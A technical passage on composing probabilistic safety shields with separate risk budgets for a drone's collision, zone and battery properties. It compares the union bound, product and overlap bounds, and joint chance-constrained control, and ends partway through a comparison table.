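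Which side commits to its strategy first also matters. Winkler and Weininger (2021), in *Stochastic Games with Disjunctions of Multiple Objectives*, give an example in which a fair coin decides whether the controller or the opponent picks one of two targets. The controller wants to reach at least one target with high probability. If the controller commits first, the opponent can mirror its strategy, so that the run reaches each target with probability exactly 0.5. If the opponent commits first, the controller can reach one of the targets with probability at least 0.75. A designer fixes a shield before the flight, so each budget must hold even against an opponent who knows the shield and the agent's policy.

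### When a fallback breaks another shield's bound

The drone's two routes show how the second assumption can fail. Suppose a careful flight on each route has the following risks, and the drone has no other options.

| Route | Collision | Zone | Battery | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the buildings | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| Through the gap | 1.95% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.45% |

Suppose the budgets are 1.5% for collisions, 1% for the zone and 0.5% for the battery. They add up to 3%, and each is above its property's minimum. Yet the collision shield blocks the gap, and the battery shield blocks the route around the buildings. Choosing between the routes at random doesn't help, because the gap can be used on at most 40% of flights to stay within the collision budget but must be used on at least 80% to stay within the battery budget (own calculation).

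A designer might connect the shields in series, so that each one checks the output of the one before it. If the agent proposes the gap, the collision shield replaces it with the route around the buildings, and the battery shield then changes it back to the gap. The drone then has a collision risk of 1.95%, above the budget of 1.5%. In the reverse order, the drone takes the route around the buildings, with a battery risk of 0.9% against a budget of 0.5%. Only the last shield is sure to keep its bound, because no later shield can override it.

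With these figures, the drone still meets the global tolerance, since either route has a total risk of at most 2.45%. The designer can infer this from the risks of the routes, but not from the budgets.

Other budgets make the same two routes usable. With 2% for collisions and 0.5% each for the zone and the battery, all three shields can allow the gap. With 1.6% for collisions and 0.7% each for the other two, the shields do not conflict as long as the drone chooses the gap at random with a probability between 40% and about 53%. A probability of 50% gives a collision risk of 1.575% and a battery risk of 0.65% (own calculation). Shields that filter single actions would miss this solution, because each action on its own is too risky for one of them.

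### Two minima of zero and a certain violation

The conflict can be far more severe. For example, a start state might have two actions, a and b, where action a never breaks property 1 but always breaks property 2, and action b does the opposite.

The minimal violation probability is 0 for each property, because always choosing a satisfies property 1 and always choosing b satisfies property 2. A policy that chooses a with probability p breaks property 1 with probability 1 − p and property 2 with probability p. Every run breaks exactly one property, so every policy breaks at least one with probability 1 (own derivation).

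The classical shield for property 1 allows only a, and the one for property 2 allows only b. Each is strongly safe with a bound of 0, but they have no allowed choice in common. If they run in series, the first shield's property is certain to fail. Shields that tolerate some risk also have no allowed choice in common if e_1 + e_2 < 1, because shield 1 requires p ≥ 1 − e_1 and shield 2 requires p ≤ e_2.

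The controller's state in the game of Winkler and Weininger has the same structure. The controller can reach either target with certainty from there, but it can't reach both. If it must reach target 1 with probability at least x and target 2 with probability at least y, then x + y can be at most 1 (own calculation).

The union bound, which needs one fixed policy, says nothing about a sum of minima that different policies achieve. If B_i is the event that the run breaks property i, then

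min over policies of Σ P(B_i) ≥ Σ (min over policies of P(B_i)).

The two sides are equal only if a single policy is the safest for every property. The left side is 1 and the right side is 0 in the example, and they are 2.2% and 1.7% for the drone. A designer who adds up the minima therefore underestimates how much of the tolerance the drone needs.

For the opponent in a game, the inequality runs the other way:

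max over opponents of Σ P(B_i) ≤ Σ (max over opponents of P(B_i)).

One opponent may be unable to do the worst for every property at once, so adding up separate worst cases is cautious.

### Conflicts that appear during the flight

Even if all three shields allow the same choice at take-off, they can still conflict later. For example, they may all allow the drone to enter a narrow street, and a closure notice may then force it to choose between the closed zone and a long way back on a low battery.

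If the shields filter actions in a finite model, the designer can look for such conflicts before the flight. The backward search for the classical shield does this if it uses only jointly allowed actions and treats every state with no such action as bad. The designer then removes every action that can lead to a dangerous state. Removing actions only shrinks the allowed sets, so the first assumption of the theorem still holds. If an action remains at take-off, the second assumption also holds (own derivation).

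Like the classical shield, this search may be too strict, because it ignores how unlikely a conflict is. The designer can instead accept conflicts that are rare enough. Let q be the highest probability with which any jointly allowed policy reaches a conflict. Then, whatever the drone does after a conflict,

P(the run breaks at least one property) ≤ e_1 + … + e_n + q.

To see why, we can split the runs that break property i into those with a conflict and those without. The first group has a probability of at most q. For the second group, consider a policy that makes the same choices as the drone's policy until a conflict and then continues within shield i. This policy always stays within shield i, so it breaks property i with probability at most e_i. Both policies produce the same conflict-free runs with the same probabilities, so the probability that the drone breaks property i without a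 conflict is also at most e_i (own derivation).

Avoiding conflicts acts like another safety property with its own risk budget. If the drone's three budgets add up to 2.6% and a conflict occurs on at most 0.4% of flights, the drone stays within its 3% tolerance.

### A common fallback policy

The designer can prevent conflicts altogether by giving all the shields the same fallback. Let f be one complete policy, such as "fly around the buildings, and land at the nearest free site if anything goes wrong". Let F_i be the probability that f breaks property i from take-off. The repair works as follows (own construction):

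1. Choose budgets with e_i ≥ F_i for every property and a sum within the global tolerance.
2. Let every shield allow f's choice after every history.
3. Let shield i allow other choices only as long as the riskiest policy within shield i breaks property i with a probability of at most e_i.
4. Execute the agent's choice if all the shields allow it, and f's choice otherwise.

Both assumptions of the theorem then hold, the first because of the third step and the second because f's choice is always jointly allowed. The offline construction of Heck and colleagues needs only a small change. It starts with a shield that allows only f's choice, instead of one that allows only the safest actions, and it uses the risk of f wherever the log has no entry.

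The risk of the fallback f matters because any shield can trigger it. Suppose the battery shield intervenes at a point that 10% of flights reach, where f has a 5% risk of collision and the most careful manoeuvre has 1%. A collision shield that calculates risk using the careful manoeuvre underestimates the drone's total collision risk by 10% × 4% = 0.4 percentage points (own calculation). If the collision shield uses f instead, its budget already covers the intervention.

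A common fallback takes away some of the agent's freedom. If f takes the drone around the buildings, its risks add up to 2.2%, which leaves 0.8 percentage points of the 3% tolerance for the agent's own choices, compared with 1.3 points if we subtract only the sum of the minima. If f flies through the gap, 0.55 points remain. The choice of f also affects how the tolerance can be divided. Going around the buildings needs a battery budget of at least 0.9%, and flying through the gap needs a collision budget of at least 1.95%.

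To find a fallback with the lowest total, the designer can minimise the expected number of broken properties. With k steps left, the recursion is

C(s, k) = min over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · (N(s, s′) + C(s′, k − 1)),

where N(s, s′) is the number of properties that the step from s to s′ breaks for the first time and C(s, 0) = 0 (own derivation). For the two-action example, C is 1 at the start, so no common fallback can meet a tolerance below 1. This is the correct result, because no policy can meet such a tolerance either.

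The recursion needs a model that tracks all the properties at once, which may be too large. If it is, the designer can write a simple fallback f by hand and calculate its risks one property at a time. For example, if f depends only on the drone's position, the risk for each property can be calculated from that property's own small model, as long as the model includes the position. A handwritten fallback is valid even if it is far from optimal, but its higher risk leaves less of the tolerance for the agent.

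### The lattice of shields for one property

Heck and colleagues also combine shields, but theirs all protect the same property. They order canonical shields by the policies they allow, so that one shield is above another if it allows every policy the other allows. A canonical shield either leaves a choice unchanged or restricts it to the safest actions. It also permits only the safest actions after any history that no policy it allows could have produced.

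These shields form a lattice, so any two of them have a least upper bound, called the join, and a greatest lower bound, called the meet. The join allows a choice if at least one of the two shields does, and the meet allows it only if both do. The top of the lattice is the shield that blocks nothing, and the bottom is the classical shield, which permits only the safest actions.

The meet of two safe shields is always safe, because both shields allow every policy that it allows. The join may be unsafe. In the five-state model, one shield may allow the risky action only in s1, and another only in s2. Both shields satisfy the threshold of 0.5, but their join allows the risky action in both states, and a policy that takes it in both is certain to fail.

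A shield's decisions can depend only on the current run. Heck and colleagues use this to prove that a shield that allows a set of policies must also allow every mixture that behaves like one of them on each history. The policy that is risky in both states behaves like the first policy on runs through s1 and like the second on runs through s2, so a shield that allows those two policies can't block it.

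The saturated shields of this model, whose parameter p limits the risky action in s1 and leaves 1 − p for s2, show how much the join can add. If the designer joins the shields with parameters p and r, the highest violation probability is

0.5 + 0.5 · |p − r|,

and for their meet it is 0.5 − 0.5 · |p − r| (own calculation). With p = 0.7 and r = 0.3, the join reaches 0.7 and the meet 0.3. Combining two shields that each use the whole threshold thus either exceeds the threshold or leaves part of it unused.

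The excess has a limit. If two canonical shields for one property have bounds e and e′, their join has a violation probability of at most e + e′ (own derivation):

1. Take a policy that the join allows. On every run, at least one of the two shields has allowed all its choices so far. Once a run leaves what one shield allows, that shield permits only the safest actions, and the other permits those too.
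2. Divide the violating runs into those on which the first shield allowed every choice up to the violation, and the rest, on which the second shield did.
3. Consider a policy that copies the original while the first shield allows its choices and takes the safest actions otherwise. It produces every run in the first group with the same probability. Since the first shield allows this policy, the first group has a probability of at most e. The same argument gives e′ for the second group.

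The five-state model reaches this limit, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The argument depends on the second rule for canonical shields. Without it, a run could alternate between risks that only one shield allows and risks that only the other allows, and the total risk could exceed the sum of the bounds.

The lattice also explains why the optimistic shield is too lenient. Heck and colleagues prove that it is the join of all saturated shields, so it allows every risk that at least one safe division of the threshold would allow. They conjecture that the pessimistic shield is the meet of all saturated shields.

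Shields for different properties don't belong to one such lattice, because "safest" refers to a single property. Every canonical collision shield permits the actions with the lowest collision risk, and every canonical battery shield permits those with the lowest battery risk. A meet within one lattice therefore keeps the safest actions and never blocks everything, but an intersection across properties may remove them. In the two-action example, the bottom shield for property 1 allows only a and the bottom shield for property 2 allows only b, so their intersection is empty. For the drone, an intersection that blocks the route around the buildings isn't a canonical collision shield, because that route has the lowest collision risk.

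A canonical shield must allow the safest actions for its own property. If every shield must instead allow the same fallback f, the intersection of any number of shields still contains f (own derivation).

### Composing controllers for stochastic games

Basset, Kwiatkowska and Wiltsche (2014), in *Compositional Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Games*, approach a related problem differently. They divide a large system into parts, compute a winning strategy for each, and combine these strategies into a controller for the whole. Their longer version, *Compositional Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games with Multiple Objectives* (2017), gives the conditions in detail. In it, they also stress the difficulty behind the two-action example, which is that a strategy for several objectives has to satisfy all of them at once.

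In this framework, a component is a part of the system with its own states and actions, such as a motor or a room. Components interact by taking shared actions together. The framework prevents conflicts through two conditions on who controls what:

- In every state where the controller moves, exactly one component is in a state that belongs to its own controller. That component's strategy makes the choice.
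- Every move that the controller has in a component must remain available in the combined system, and the environment must not be able to change its effect.

Once each component has a fixed strategy, only chance and the environment's choices remain. Researchers already had rules for verifying such systems. Under the simplest rule, if component 1 meets requirement 1 whatever its environment does, and component 2 meets requirement 2, the combined system meets both. Basset and colleagues prove that every such rule also works for the combined game and strategy. The requirements must depend only on the sequence of actions, because components learn about each other only through shared actions.

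The framework can handle risk budgets because it covers requirements on expected total reward. If a component receives a reward of 1 when it first breaks its safety property, its expected total reward is its violation probability. If the two components have budgets e_1 and e_2, both bounds carry over to the combined game, and the union bound limits the total risk to e_1 + e_2 (own derivation). However, Basset and colleagues leave some other probability thresholds to future work, such as keeping a long-run average above a target with a probability of at least 90%.

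The guarantee can be empty here too. The verification rules assume a fair environment, one that lets every component make progress infinitely often. If the components inevitably block each other, no fair environment exists, so every strategy vacuously meets every requirement. The additive theorem's guarantee is also empty when no policy stays within all the shields.

The drone's three shields don't fit this framework because they all check every action of a single flight controller, which the first condition on control rules out. The framework would fit a drone with a separate power unit that switches between two batteries while the flight controller steers. The power unit and the flight controller would each select their own actions, and neither could override the other.

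One component's guarantee can also depend on another's. *Assume-Guarantee Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games* (Wiltsche, 2015) gives the example of a heating controller that keeps a room at 20 °C or more if the windows are closed at least 30% of the time. Similarly, the flight controller could guarantee a collision risk of at most 1.5% if the power unit fails with a probability of at most 0.3%. If the power unit guarantees the 0.3% bound unconditionally, both bounds hold for the combined system.

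The designer must still find compatible thresholds. The method of Basset and colleagues first computes which targets each component can achieve, then looks for a combination that works for all of them. In their worked example, the first component can reach a target of 9/8 if a shared quantity stays at or below 1/4. The second can keep that quantity at or below 1/4 and its own cost at or below 3/4. The user chooses only 9/8 and 3/4, and the method finds the linking bound of 1/4. Risk budgets need a similar check, because a budget that suits one shield is useless if the others block every policy that meets it.

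The main benefit is that the designer never has to build the combined game, which may be very large. Chen, Forejt and colleagues also show in *On Stochastic Games with Multiple Objectives* that solving a game for several objectives at once is hard in general. However, each choice in the compositional method depends on the history of only one component, so some requirements that are achievable in the combined game are not achievable with this method. For example, a flight controller with access to the battery charge might take the shorter route when the charge is low. In the compositional version, it can do so only if the power unit signals the low charge through a shared action.

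## How far does the sum of the bounds overstate the true risk?

When the assumptions of the additive theorem hold, the drone's total risk is at most the sum of the budgets, and it can be well below that sum. The designer can use the size of the gap to decide whether a more exact calculation is worth the effort.

Suppose that the drone breaks the collision property on 2% of flights, and the zone and battery properties on 0.5% each. The probability that a flight breaks at least one property is then at least the largest single risk, 2%, and at most the sum, 3%. In general, if B_i is the event that the run breaks property i,

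max P(B_i) ≤ P(at least one B_i) ≤ min(1, Σ P(B_i)).

The true risk can be as low as 2% if every zone or battery violation happens on a flight that also has a collision, or as high as 3% if no flight breaks two properties. With n properties, the sum is at most n times the true risk.

The exact gap has a simple form. Let K be the number of properties that a run breaks. The sum of the single risks is the expected value of K, and the true risk is the probability that K is at least 1, so

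Σ P(B_i) − P(K ≥ 1) = E[max(K − 1, 0)] (own derivation).

The sum counts a flight once for every property it breaks, so it overstates the risk when some flights break more than one. The risks above give 300 violations in 10,000 flights. If 30 flights break exactly two properties and none breaks all three, only 270 flights break at least one property, and the true risk is 2.7%.

An agent may also leave part of its budgets unused, so the slack (the global tolerance minus the risk incurred) is the unused budget plus the surplus counts.

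### Exclusive, identical and independent violations

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a planner for vehicles such as small aircraft. A user can ask for a plan that reaches a place within 30 minutes with less than a 0.001% probability of failure. The planner uses the union bound to divide a tolerance Δ among N conditions, and the paper works out how far the bound overstates the true risk in three cases. In each case, we assume that every condition uses its full budget.

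- **Mutually exclusive violations.** A run that violates one condition satisfies all the others. K is never more than 1, so there is no slack.
- **Identical violations.** A run that violates one condition violates all of them. The joint risk then equals each single risk, which is Δ/N, and the slack is Δ · (N − 1)/N. With three properties and a 3% tolerance, the true risk is 1%.
- **Independent violations.** The probability that a run violates nothing is the product of the single probabilities of success, so the joint risk is 1 − (1 − δ_1) · … · (1 − δ_N), where δ_i is the budget of condition i.

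In the independent case, the slack is only of second order, meaning that it shrinks with the square of the tolerance. Since 1 − x is at most e^(−x), the joint risk is at least 1 − e^(−Δ), and the slack is therefore at most Δ²/2 (own derivation). Ono and colleagues give a true risk of about 0.99% for a tolerance of 1%, and the formula puts it at 0.995% or more. The gap becomes large only when the risks themselves are large (own calculations):

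| Single risks | Sum | Joint risk if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Three of 1% | 3% | 2.97% |
| Ten of 1% | 10% | 9.6% |
| Ten of 10% | 100% | 65% |

In their review of chance-constrained optimisation, *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, Geng and Xie (2019) point out that the union bound can be conservative even when the conditions are independent and the budgets optimal. With independent conditions and a tolerance of 3%, however, the bound overstates the true risk by at most 0.045 percentage points. When the tolerance is small, the gap can be large only if violations tend to occur together.

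Ono and colleagues expect most practical problems to lie closer to the exclusive case than to the identical one. They argue that a vehicle can't hit two separate obstacles at once, and that a collision at one time step doesn't usually imply a collision at another. For the drone's three properties, the size of the overstatement depends on whether the violations share a cause. A single gust might push the drone into the closed zone and then force a detour that empties the battery, and that flight would count twice in the sum.

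### Measured slack in trajectory planning

Experiments with many time steps have found far more slack than independence would produce. *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises* (Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard, 2019) reports an experiment in planning the motion of two masses connected by a spring and a damper. Neither mass was allowed to cross a line at any of 20 time steps, which makes 40 conditions. When the required probability of success was at least 60%, the plan made with the union bound succeeded in 95.8% of 10,000 simulations. When the requirement was 80%, the success rate was 97.8%.

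Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation*, found a similar pattern in two other tasks, each planned over 20 time steps. In one, a drone carrying a payload of unknown mass flew past three obstacles of uncertain shape. In the other, a car had to keep its distance from a pedestrian whose behaviour was uncertain.

The table compares the measured failure rates with 1 − e^(−Δ), the lowest rate possible if the conditions were independent and used their full budgets (own calculation).

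| Task | Tolerance | Measured failures | Lowest rate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two masses | 20% | 2.2% | 18.1% |
| Two masses | 40% | 4.2% | 33.0% |
| Drone | 5% | 1.3% | 4.9% |
| Drone | 10% | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| Drone | 20% | 3.9% | 18.1% |
| Drone | 30% | 6.0% | 25.9% |
| Car | 5% | 0.3% | 4.9% |
| Car | 10% | 1.2% | 9.5% |

The slack is more likely to come from errors that persist over time than from a poor division of the tolerance, since the planners in both papers optimised the budgets. For example, the payload's mass is unknown but stays the same throughout the flight, so a drone that is off course at one step is probably off course at the next. In the drone and car tasks, some of the slack comes from the planner's approximation of the uncertain state by a normal distribution rather than from the union bound.

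The slack usually increased the control effort that the plans required. Lew and colleagues compared the union bound with a method that accounts for the correlations by checking whole sampled trajectories. At a tolerance of 10%, the drone's control effort was 61.8 with the union bound and 54.0 with the sampling method. At 5%, the union bound required less effort, 69.9 compared with 76.6. The sampling method also leaves slack, because it limits how severe the worst violations are as well as how often they occur. Its drone failed on 2.1% of runs at the 5% tolerance.

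### Why more time steps make the sum worse

Lew and colleagues warn that a planner based on the union bound may find no feasible plan when the time steps become finer. Their comparisons all use 20 steps, so they don't measure this effect, but a simple calculation shows it.

Suppose wind moves the drone sideways at random, with independent and normally distributed shifts (a Brownian motion), and the boundary of the closed zone runs parallel to its route. If the probability that the drone is inside the zone at the end of the flight is 1.5%, the probability that it enters the zone at some point during the flight is twice as high, 3%, because a drone that has reached the boundary is equally likely to end up on either side of it. A planner checks the drone's position at evenly spaced times and adds up the probabilities of finding it inside the zone (own calculation).

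| Number of checks | Sum of the risks | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.7% | at most 3% |
| 100 | 35% | at most 3% |
| 300 | more than 100% | at most 3% |

When a flight stays in the zone for longer, every check adds to the sum, but the true risk hardly changes. With a 3% tolerance, a planner that relies on the sum would have to keep the drone much farther from the zone than necessary, and with enough checks it might not find a route.

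Using fewer checks can make the sum understate the risk instead. *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs*, a 2016 paper on robot motion planning, says that a sum over waypoints may be too high or too low because it ignores collisions between them. Adding up the risks of whole time intervals includes those collisions, but *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (2020) notes that this still neglects the correlation between intervals. Another option is to simulate the whole path. In *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015) use simulation to estimate a path's collision probability, then enlarge or shrink the obstacles in the plan until the estimate matches the target.

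A component shield that uses the recursion for V avoids the problem, because a run never leaves the "broken" state and the recursion therefore counts each flight at most once. In terms of probabilities,

P(the run ever breaks the property) = Σ P(the first violation is at step t).

First violations at different steps are mutually exclusive, so this sum is exact (own derivation). For the drone, surplus counts therefore add to the overstatement only when summing over the three properties, rather than over 60 combinations of property and time step.

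### The product formula

If violations of different properties are independent, the designer can replace the sum by the product formula:

P(at least one B_i) = 1 − (1 − P(B_1)) · … · (1 − P(B_n)).

The formula allows slightly larger budgets than the sum does. With three equal budgets and a tolerance of 3%, each can be 1 − 0.97^(1/3), or 1.010%, instead of 1%. With a tolerance of 50%, each can be 20.6% instead of 16.7% (own calculations).

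Even if gusts are independent, the violations can be dependent because the agent reacts to what has happened. For example, an agent might first take an action with a 0.5 probability of breaking property 1. If property 1 breaks, the agent takes no further risk. Otherwise, it takes an action that is certain to break property 2. Half of all runs break property 1 and the other half break property 2, so each single risk is 0.5 and the joint risk is 1. The product formula gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 (own example).

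Shields with a budget of 0.5 for each property would allow this agent, because it stays within both bounds. A designer who relied on the product formula would believe the total risk was at most 0.75, but every run fails.

The behaviour in this example is quite ordinary. If a crash ends the flight, only the flights that have avoided a crash can still run out of battery later. For two properties, the product formula is safe exactly when

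P(B_1 and B_2) ≥ P(B_1) · P(B_2),

and an early end to failed flights makes the left-hand side smaller.

With small tolerances, the possible error is as small as the gain. If each of the drone's three budgets is 1.010% and a flight always ends at its first violation, the total risk can reach 3.03% instead of 3%. This small excess breaks the guarantee, while the formula adds only 0.01 percentage points to each property's budget. At higher tolerances, the formula adds more to each budget, but the total risk can also exceed the tolerance by more.

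*Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) describes both adding and multiplying waypoint risks as overly conservative. This may be true of typical paths, where errors persist from one waypoint to the next, but the example shows that multiplying isn't overly conservative for every agent.

The formula is valid if the designer can prove independence. Li and colleagues do this for a plan with fixed control inputs and normally distributed noise. The deviations at different time steps are correlated, but rotating the coordinates turns them into independent components. Li and colleagues then choose an interval for each component so that all the conditions hold whenever every component stays within its interval. Because the components are independent, the probability that they all stay within their intervals is the product of their individual probabilities.

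In the task with the two masses, this method reduced the cost by 18% at the 60% requirement and by 12% at the 80% requirement, compared with the union bound (own calculation from the paper's figures). The success rates were 77% and 91%, much closer to the requirements. In a second task, involving an aircraft's pitch, the method took 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 1.8 for the union bound. The proof assumes that the inputs don't depend on the noise, so it doesn't apply to a shielded agent, which chooses each action after seeing the effects of earlier gusts.

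### Subtracting the overlaps

Instead of assuming independence, the designer can subtract the runs that the sum counts more than once. For two properties, the result is exact:

P(B_1 or B_2) = P(B_1) + P(B_2) − P(B_1 and B_2).

For three properties, subtracting all three pairwise overlaps from the sum removes too much. If a run breaks all three properties, the sum counts it three times and the subtraction removes it three times, so the result leaves it out.

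Hunter's bound, from 1976, avoids this by subtracting only some of the overlaps. Draw each property as a point, and connect the points with n − 1 lines so that they form a tree, meaning that all the points are connected and there are no loops. Then

P(at least one B_i) ≤ Σ P(B_i) − Σ P(B_i and B_j),

where the second sum runs over the connected pairs. The bound holds because a run that breaks k properties picks out k points of the tree. Without loops, at most k − 1 lines can connect these points, so the right-hand side still counts the run at least once. The best tree is the one with the largest total overlap.

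Suppose the drone with single risks of 2%, 0.5% and 0.5% breaks both the collision and zone properties on 0.3% of flights, both the collision and battery properties on 0.1%, and both the zone and battery properties on 0.05%. The best tree uses the first two pairs, so the bound is 3% − 0.3% − 0.1% = 2.6% (own calculation).

Baker and Toomey (2016), in *Efficient Relaxations for Joint Chance Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow*, subtract a different overlap. They want to keep every voltage in a local electricity grid below its limit when the output of solar panels is uncertain. If all n voltages exceed their limits together, the sum counts this event n times, which is n − 1 times too many. They therefore use

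P(at least one B_i) ≤ Σ P(B_i) − (n − 1) · P(all B_i).

Hunter's bound is always at least as tight, because it also subtracts n − 1 overlaps, and any two violations are at least as likely to occur together as all of them are (own derivation).

If the probability of all violations together is unknown, Baker and Toomey replace it with a lower limit from Fréchet's inequality:

P(all B_i) ≥ max(0, Σ P(B_i) − (n − 1)).

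This version needs only the single risks, but it rarely helps. With three properties, the limit is above zero only if the single risks add up to more than 200%. The drone's risks add up to 3%, so the bound is the same as the union bound. Baker and Toomey acknowledge that this is likely whenever the risks are small or numerous. In their application, they instead estimate the overlap from a small number of samples, so the result is only as reliable as that estimate.

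*Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) derives upper bounds on the risk of a whole path that are less conservative than the union bound. It also derives lower bounds, which remain valid for continuous motion because a failure at a sampled time is also a failure of the continuous path.

### Why shields can rarely subtract an overlap

A planner knows the plan whose overlaps it calculates. A shield's guarantee has to cover every policy that the shields jointly allow, and each policy has its own overlaps. To subtract anything from the sum of the budgets, the designer needs a lower limit on the overlap that holds for all these policies:

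P(at least one B_i) ≤ Σ e_i − Σ (min over allowed policies of P(B_i and B_j)).

The second sum again runs over the pairs in a tree. The minimum overlap for a pair is usually close to zero. It can't exceed the lowest risk that any allowed policy achieves for either property, so if one allowed policy never enters the closed zone, the minimum is zero for every pair that includes the zone. A pair's minimum is also zero if some allowed policy breaks both properties but never on the same flight.

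The overlap between violations of two properties has a useful lower limit only when something outside the agent's control breaks both at once. Suppose that a fault just after take-off empties the battery and makes the drone crash on 0.2% of flights, whatever the agent does. Then at least 0.2% of flights violate both the collision and battery properties under every policy, so the designer can let the budgets add up to 3.2% and still meet the 3% tolerance (own example).

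The designer could also search for the allowed policy that maximizes the whole expression, the single risks minus the overlaps. Overlaps depend on how the properties interact during a flight, so this search needs a model that tracks the properties together. With such a model, the designer can calculate the joint risk directly and no longer needs the bound.

### Worst cases that exclude each other

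The sum of the budgets can be too high even if no run breaks two properties. Suppose the opponent in a stochastic game can trigger either of two hazards but not both. Hazard 1 breaks property 1 with probability 0.1, and hazard 2 breaks property 2 with the same probability. The controller can do nothing about either hazard.

Each property has a worst-case risk of 0.1, because the opponent can always trigger the corresponding hazard. The budgets must therefore be at least 0.1 each, and they add up to 0.2. However, if the opponent triggers hazard 1 with probability p and hazard 2 otherwise, the total risk is

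0.1 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.1.

The true worst case is therefore half the sum. With ten such hazards, the budgets would add up to 1, but the true worst case would still be 0.1 (own example).

Overlap bounds can't correct this error, because the violations don't overlap. For any fixed opponent strategy, the sum of the individual risks equals the true risk.

An agent's own choices have the same effect. Shields that always allow both of the drone's routes need budgets of at least 1.95% for collisions (because of the gap), 0.1% for the zone and 0.9% for the battery (because of the way around the buildings). These add up to 2.95%, but a flight can take only one route, so the total risk is at most 2.45% (own calculation). The separate budgets therefore leave only 0.05 percentage points of the 3% tolerance for other risks, although at least 0.55 points are free.

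## When is it better to compute the joint risk exactly?

The designer can also avoid dividing the tolerance by replacing the drone's three shields and their budgets with one shield, for which the event to avoid is breaking at least one property. The designer merges all the bad states into a single state called "failed", which no run can leave, and applies the recursion for V to it. This gives V_joint(s, h), the lowest probability that any policy can achieve of breaking at least one property from state s within h steps.

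The shields of Heck and colleagues apply directly to the joint risk, because their framework uses one set of bad states and one threshold ν. With ν = 3%, their offline construction gives a shield that keeps every agent within the global tolerance. No other shield can override it, and it can always fall back on a safest action. To allow both of the drone's routes, it needs a tolerance of only 2.45%, the risk of the riskier route, whereas separate budgets need 2.95%.

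Merging doesn't remove the conflict between strong safety and strong permissiveness. With a joint shield, the designer no longer has to divide the tolerance among properties, but still has to divide it among the possible courses of a flight. In the five-state model, this means deciding how much of the threshold the agent may use in s1 and how much in s2.

The joint risk can also rank policies differently from the sum of the individual risks. Suppose one policy breaks all three properties together on 1% of flights, and another breaks exactly one property on 2% of flights. The individual risks add up to 3% for the first policy and 2% for the second, so a designer who minimises the sum chooses the second, even though it fails on twice as many flights (own example).

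### What the joint calculation costs

If the properties only forbid certain states of one shared model, calculating the joint risk exactly takes the least computation. The recursion covers the same states as for a single property, and the designer runs it once instead of once per property. One "failed" state is enough, because the joint risk doesn't depend on which property fails first.

Properties that need automata cost more. If the automaton for property i has m_i states besides "broken", the joint model has at most

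|S| · m_1 · … · m_n + 1

states, where |S| is the size of the original model (own derivation). The drone's zone automaton has two such states, "open" and "closed", so it only doubles the model. With ten zones that open and close separately, the joint model is 1,024 times as large as the original. Ten separate products would together be only about 20 times as large.

The product state space grows fastest when each property belongs to a component with its own state space. Ten components with 100 states each have 1,000 states in total, but their product has 100^10 = 10^20 states. A computer that updates a billion states per second would need about 3,200 years for one step of the recursion (own calculation).

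There is a shortcut if every component has its own actions and its own independent random events. The lowest joint risk then follows from the separate tables:

1 − V_joint(s_1, …, s_n) = (1 − V_1(s_1)) · … · (1 − V_n(s_n)).

With no steps left, both sides are 1 if no component has failed and 0 otherwise. With one more step, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values, and the controller can maximise each factor separately (own derivation). The formula gives only the lowest risk, so an agent that reacts in one component to events in another can still exceed the product of the separate bounds. The shortcut also doesn't apply to the drone, because a single steering action affects all three properties.

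### The cheapest policy within a joint tolerance

A shield lets the agent choose among the allowed actions. A designer who knows the costs as well as the probabilities can compute which policy meets the tolerance at the lowest expected total cost. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues do this in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, where the run must stay in a safe set throughout with a probability of at least α. For the drone, α would be 97%.

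The method has four steps:

1. Add a binary flag b to the state. The flag is 1 at a safe start and switches to 0 for good when the run leaves the safe set.
2. Choose a number λ ≥ 0, and subtract λ from the cost of every run that ends with b = 1. This is the Lagrangian form of the problem, in which λ acts as the price of safety. For a fixed λ, an ordinary recursion finds the best policy:

   J(x, b, 0) = final cost of x − λ · b

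   J(x, b, h) = min over u of [cost of u in x + expected value of J(x′, b′, h − 1)]

3. Find the right λ by bisection. A higher λ never makes the best policy less safe or less costly. The search therefore starts with an interval from 0 to a value that is certainly high enough, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the lowest sufficient λ.
4. Mix the two deterministic policies at the ends of the final interval. The policy at the lower end succeeds with probability V_low, which is slightly too small, and the one at the upper end with V_high, which is sufficient. Before the run, choose the safer policy with probability

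   p = (α − V_low) / (V_high − V_low)

   and follow the chosen policy to the end. The overall success probability is then exactly α.

Two policies are enough because each policy is a point in a plane whose axes are cost and success probability. Mixing two policies gives the points on the line segment between them, and the best achievable boundary consists of such segments. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues also show that after M bisection steps, the mixture's cost exceeds the optimum by at most 0.25 · 2^(−M) times the length of the initial interval.

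Suppose the drone has a fast policy with a joint risk of 4% and a cost of 10, and a careful policy with a joint risk of 2% and a cost of 14. Choosing between them with equal probability gives a risk of 3% and a cost of 12 (own example). However, the 3% holds only before the random choice, and afterwards half of all flights start with a known risk of 4%. An operator who wants every flight to start within the tolerance would have to use the careful policy.

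### Comparisons with the union bound

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues compared their method with a 2015 method by Ono, Pavone and colleagues, which applies the union bound to time steps. The 2015 method adds a penalty of λ for every step that the run spends outside the safe set, whereas the method with the flag adds it only once.

In the first two tasks, a vehicle moving at constant speed under random disturbances chose its direction to stay close to a central point over 20 steps. In the second task, the area around that point was unsafe, so the positions that best met this aim were forbidden. The third task was to catch as many fish as possible over 100 steps while keeping the stock at 13 units or more, because a smaller stock almost never recovers.

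| Task | Required success | Measure | Flag | Union bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, first task | 90% | Cost | 7,260 | 7,580 |
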